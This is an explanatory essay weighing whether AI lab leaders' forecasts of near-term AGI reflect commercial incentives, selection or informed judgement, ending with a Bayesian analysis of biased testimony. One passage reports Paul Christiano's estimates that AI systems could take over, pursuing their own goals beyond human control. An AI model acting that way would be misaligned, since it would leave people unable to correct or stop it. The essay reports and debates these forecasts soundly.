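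OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft by 9 June 2026, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, a note for the financial data company PitchBook. OpenAI later postponed its IPO, and the draft has stayed private. There is therefore no public legal document to compare with Greg Brockman's statement that AGI has arrived, the boldest by any leader of a frontier lab. If OpenAI revives the offering, it will have to decide whether to repeat Brockman's view to investors, define AGI in a way they can test, or leave the word out.

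## Do commercial incentives explain the claims?

People who run frontier labs gain when investors believe that AGI is near. That gives them a motive to exaggerate, but an honest executive would gain from the belief too. At least four explanations fit what they say in public:

| Explanation | What it means | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | They know the evidence is weaker than they claim | Later dates in private than in public, and former employees who expose the difference |
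| Sincere belief bent by interest | They believe it, partly because it suits them | The same dates in private, moving earlier as the speaker's stake grows |
| Selection | People who already expected AGI soon founded or joined the labs | Early dates before they had a stake, and little change after they leave |
| Informed judgement | They have seen results that outsiders haven't | Better short-range forecasts than outsiders make, and outsiders who move towards them as results come out |

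Several of these explanations can be true of one person. A researcher might join a lab because she expects AGI soon, learn something from its unpublished results, and then overstate it at a product launch.

### Emails, leavers and early believers

Private documents are the best test of deliberate exaggeration. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a September 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and worried that the company structure he wanted would give him sole control of the technology. Musk was their most important donor, and he threatened to stop funding them. They would hardly have challenged him if they had thought of AGI only as a story for donors. The email shows that they took AGI seriously in 2017, but it does not show whether lab leaders believe the dates they give now.

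Former employees could also expose a difference between private and public views, but few have so far. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Serazio (2026), *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*). Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI, was more suspicious. In his October 2025 interview, he said the industry was overselling its agents and speculated that fundraising might be the reason.

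There is better evidence for selection, meaning that AI companies attract people who already believe AGI is near. Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote in 2011, when the company was a small startup, that he saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same year in October 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI. Neither man's date moved much earlier as his stake grew, as we would expect it to have done if that stake had influenced his beliefs.

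Selection can make belief in near-term AGI more common at a lab than in the field, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. Suppose 5% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. They would then make up 34% of its research staff. Their agreement would be weak evidence that AGI is near, because most of them held the view before they saw the lab's internal work.

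No published survey seems to have recorded both when lab employees expect AGI and how much stock each one owns. The closest data are mixed. In Armstrong's collection of old predictions, people who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, although few of them had much money at stake. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. Working in the industry therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people predict very early dates, but most people in the industry don't own shares in a frontier lab.

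Comparing executives doesn't isolate the effect of fundraising either. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman each run an AI division funded by a very profitable parent company, so neither has to find outside investors. Suleyman's forecast in early 2026 was nonetheless for a much earlier date than Hassabis's, but they used different definitions, and both had products to sell.

The science writer Philip Ball goes further than most critics. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. The deadlines that Musk and Dario Amodei missed support this. But Hassabis came closer than a panel of experts and superforecasters in predicting when AI would solve a Millennium problem, probably because he knew what his own researchers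 were doing. Insiders have better information than outsiders but worse incentives, and which matters more depends on the claim. Their information helps most in predicting what a model will do in the next year or so, and much less in predicting when AI will match people at everything.

### Three people with less to gain

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had recently estimated that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, having previously thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more. He was still worried in November 2026, when he said in a series of lectures in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

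Hinton could afford to leave Google, which had bought his startup for $44 million ten years earlier, so resigning was less of a sacrifice for him than it would have been for most employees. He now hosts the lectures that carry his name. Their main sponsor is the insurer Manulife, and one founding partner is the Global Risk Institute, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. An insurer's funding of talks about danger could be read as self-interested, which shows how easy it is to find an interest behind almost anyone's opinion. Hinton's case is stronger evidence that he is sincere than that he is right, because his mistaken forecast about radiologists was also sincere.

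Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, or else forfeit shares they had already earned. He refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Someone who expects AGI soon should value such shares above their market price, so the sacrifice may have looked even larger to him. In the end he kept the shares, because OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

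He now leads the AI Futures Project, and his reputation would suffer if AGI turned out to be distant. But soon after publishing AI 2027, he pushed back his median estimate for AGI's arrival, even though doing so was embarrassing. That revision is better evidence of honest forecasting than his refusal to sign, because people can make sacrifices for beliefs they never re-examine.

Paul Christiano is harder to classify. He led alignment research at OpenAI, helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback, and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. On 9 September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns a large share of it. His forecasts became more alarming over the next ten weeks:

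- On 9 September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three.
- In the Toronto lectures of 9 to 11 November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high", and "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, in *Driverless*).
- On 16 November he told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, in *Paul Christiano*).

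Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. A takeover is a different event from AGI, though he expects it to follow from AI that is much better than people at almost everything. The coin-flip estimate also applies only if AI development continues at full speed, while his September figures allow for the chance that labs or governments slow down, so the two aren't directly comparable.

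Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. This is consistent with his view being an informed judgement, but the results were public, so he didn't need a seat on the board to learn of them. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, but newspapers still introduced him by his new position, as Gibbs (2026) did in the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

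Christiano's proposal would be expensive for OpenAI. He wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share this view. His critics are more suspicious of the company than of him. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* points out that only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, don't also sit on the company's board. An agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to appoint a second such director by late October, and the site calls the timing of the announcement a public relations move. That motive, if real, would explain why OpenAI chose Christiano but not why he holds his views.

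These three cases make it hard to believe that money explains every forecast that AGI is near, but they can't establish what causes such forecasts in general. All three men are well known because they gave warnings, while an engineer who leaves a lab thinking that AGI is 40 years away seldom gets public attention. All three had also spent years on AI or its risks before they spoke, so their views could reflect the kind of people who choose that work, even where money had no influence.

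### Do the claims come just before the money?

If executives talk about AGI to raise funds, their boldest statements should come shortly before funding rounds. The table lists some of the best-known statements by Altman, Musk and Amodei, each with a deal from around the same time.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Nearby deal |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | xAI raised $6 billion seven weeks later |
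| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" possible as early as 2026 | Amazon invested another $4 billion six weeks later |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI confident that it knew how to build AGI | OpenAI announced a $40 billion round 12 weeks later |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI to write 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion a week earlier |
| Altman, August 2025 | AGI not a useful term | OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October |
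| Altman, December 2025 | AGI might have "whooshed by" | OpenAI announced $110 billion in February |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 | xAI had raised $20 billion earlier that month |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI possibly one to two years off | Anthropic raised $30 billion in February |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | SpaceX had gone public in June |
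| Altman, September 2026 | AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" | OpenAI raised $11 billion in November |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Labs must slow down | Anthropic went public in November |

Five of the eight statements that powerful AI was near or already here came in the months before a deal, but this is weak evidence that fundraising prompted them, because these companies raise money almost constantly. If a lab announces four evenly spaced deals a year, 48 of the 52 weeks fall within six weeks before or after a deal, so a remark made on a random day would nearly always look well timed. Altman also played down the term AGI twice when his company was about to sell shares, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fundraising drove the claims.

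A handful of statements can't show cause in either direction, especially when someone picked them because they were famous. A proper test would collect everything the executives said over several years. People who didn't know the dates would rate how strong each claim was, and researchers would compare claims made in the weeks before a deal with those made in other weeks. Even then, a lab might both raise money and make bold claims because it had just trained a better model.

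### Conduct that seems to cost money

Companies' actions may be more informative than their statements if those actions require a sacrifice. On 11 September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also said that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, though he didn't know how anyone could estimate the risk (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

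OpenAI would probably have delayed its share sale even without safety concerns. Ma notes that the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already leaning towards a delay. The main reason then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled after its offering, and markets were still unsettled in September. Giving up a large share sale could still be a real sacrifice for a company that expects to spend far more than it takes in for years, and safety may have been a further reason to wait. But safety was also a more attractive reason to give in public than a fear that investors would pay too little.

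The day after that interview, Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Altman said the leading labs might be close to a pact, and Musk later supported the idea too, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A lab risks little by calling for everyone to slow down together. If two labs each spend $50 billion a year mainly to keep up with the other, both could halve their spending without losing customers, but either would fall behind if it did so alone. A lab that is already behind would gain from a general pause, which may be why critics distrusted Musk when he signed an open letter asking for one in March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI.

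Amodei also promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. This promise is better evidence that he is serious, because outsiders can see whether the company keeps it, and the evaluators may find things that embarrass the company.

Labs have also held back their own models. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment. This seems to have cost OpenAI little, since it used most of the chips freed by its August restrictions for other work and released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after the report. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, could be more expensive if it lasts. But Anthropic had already collected the money from its IPO, and a lab that is short of chips also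 saves money by not offering its most demanding models to everyone.

This conduct is evidence that executives take the dangers of their current models seriously, which makes it less likely that all the talk is salesmanship. It is weaker evidence about when they expect AGI, since a company could hold back a model because it is good at hacking and still believe that AGI is 20 years away.

### Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

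Many critics think warnings of AI catastrophe are part of the industry's sales pitch. Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster generate press and impress investors, and that the greater threat comes from the companies themselves. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that an insider who warns that AI could end humanity is also claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

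Critics often call this "criti-hype". The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 for critics who accept a company's inflated claims and turn them into warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses it for companies that criticise themselves to make their technology sound powerful. Jones complains that journalists repeated Coxon's warning without asking for evidence, and says there was no evidence of AI improving itself. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but Jones doesn't discuss the figures OpenAI had published by October on how much research its agents were doing.

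The theory that warnings of extinction are advertising fits investors better than customers. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that a technology able to wipe out civilisation sounds as if it could easily handle someone's email. But when he examined more than seventy commercials for AI, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction sold AI to customers, companies would presumably have used it in their commercials.

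Warnings also carry risks for the companies. Reuters reported that more US lawmakers were calling for new rules after two Anthropic researchers, Coxon and Evan Hubinger, spoke out in September. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which would have been a strange moment to provoke Congress for publicity, although the share sale still succeeded.

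Some critics reply that the companies want regulation that benefits them. A licence that costs $20 million a year would take less than 0.1% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, but it would shut out a startup with sales of $10 million. The online essay *AGI Hype* argues that the companies also benefit if governments concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, because few rules will then cover the AI these companies actually sell, in areas such as copyright, transparency and the concentration of power.

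The political spending of OpenAI's leaders doesn't fit the first version well. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman backed away from the pledge after a public outcry. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Someone planning to use licences to keep out competitors would not have changed sides. The second version is harder to test, because a company trying to distract governments from its current products would also oppose strict rules.

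The news site Zeteo published Marx's essay and an opposing one by Nate Soares on consecutive days. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He also asks why companies that are so worried don't stop. Marx could ask the same question to suggest bad faith. The companies usually answer that a less careful rival would go ahead without them, which is a real problem but also gives them a very convenient reason to continue.

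Soares is president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has no AI products to sell. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years because he thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year over that time, with a 7% return, would now have about $138,000. Few people would give that up just for publicity. But he also co-wrote a bestseller on the subject, and he stopped saving long before any of the 2026 evidence existed. His conduct supports the view that believers are sincere, but it is weak evidence on whether the latest models should make anyone else more worried.

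Serazio accepts that a warning can be true and still work as advertising. This seems right, but it means that a warning's usefulness to a company can't settle whether the danger is real.

### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Yann LeCun's company is developing an alternative to large language models, so his claim that they won't lead to human-level AI also helps promote his company. If commercial interest is a reason to give Amodei's dates less weight, the same applies to LeCun's scepticism. In LeCun's favour, he was already making this claim in 2022, when he worked for Meta and the company was investing heavily in language models. Like Legg and Kokotajlo, he held his belief before he had a stake in it.

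Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said in December 2025 that current technology had at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI, and that the industry's data-centre spending could not pay off. IBM sells consulting and relatively small models to large businesses, many of which are cautious. If AI develops gradually, these customers will want advice on fitting it into their existing systems. If AGI arrives in two years, they may not need IBM. Krishna may be right, but his forecast suits IBM about as well as Altman's suits OpenAI.

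Authors and commentators need an audience. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell a book that calls AI a con, and Gary Marcus has a newsletter whose readers expect him to find faults. Pull the Plug, a campaign against AI that published Jones's essay, asks visitors for donations. Zeteo put most of both its essays behind a paywall, so it could profit whoever was right. These sums are tiny compared with the proceeds of a share sale, but a reputation can be as hard to give up as money. Marcus has at least risked his own money by offering large bets with clear terms.

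### How much should a biased witness change anyone's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an interested person's claim is worth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near and then hears a speaker say that it is. The new probability is:

P = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

*a* is the chance that the speaker would say AGI is near if it were, and *b* is the chance that the speaker would say so if it were not. The numbers below are invented. In this example, the chief executive nearly always says that AGI is near, while the disinterested expert usually says so only when it is.

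| What the listener hears | a | b | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive says AGI is near | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| A disinterested expert says AGI is near | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| A chief executive does not say it | 5% | 20% | 10% |

The chief executive's claim raises the probability by only four percentage points, while the expert's raises it by 30. Silence from the chief executive would be much more informative than the claim, because staying silent goes against their interest.

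If five chief executives made the claim independently, the probability would rise from 30% to about 50%. But they read the same research, know the same people and need the same investors, so their five claims may be little more informative than one. If an expert with no shares joined the field because they believed in early AGI, and would repeat that belief whatever happened, *b* is nearly as high as *a* and the listener also learns almost nothing. Christiano's rising estimates and Kokotajlo's decision to push his date back are both more informative than another forecast from someone who has never changed their mind.

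An executive's claim that AGI is near would count as evidence against it only if executives were more likely to say so when AGI wasn't near (*b*) than when it was (*a*). This could happen if a lab on the verge of AGI kept quiet to avoid regulation or theft. With *a* at 50% and *b* at 80%, the claim would lower the probability that AGI is near from 30% to 21%. But successful labs would need a specific reason to hide their progress, and wanting to raise money isn't one, since a lab close to AGI would want money too. A listener should usually discount the claim heavily and stay close to 30%, instead of concluding that AGI must be far away.
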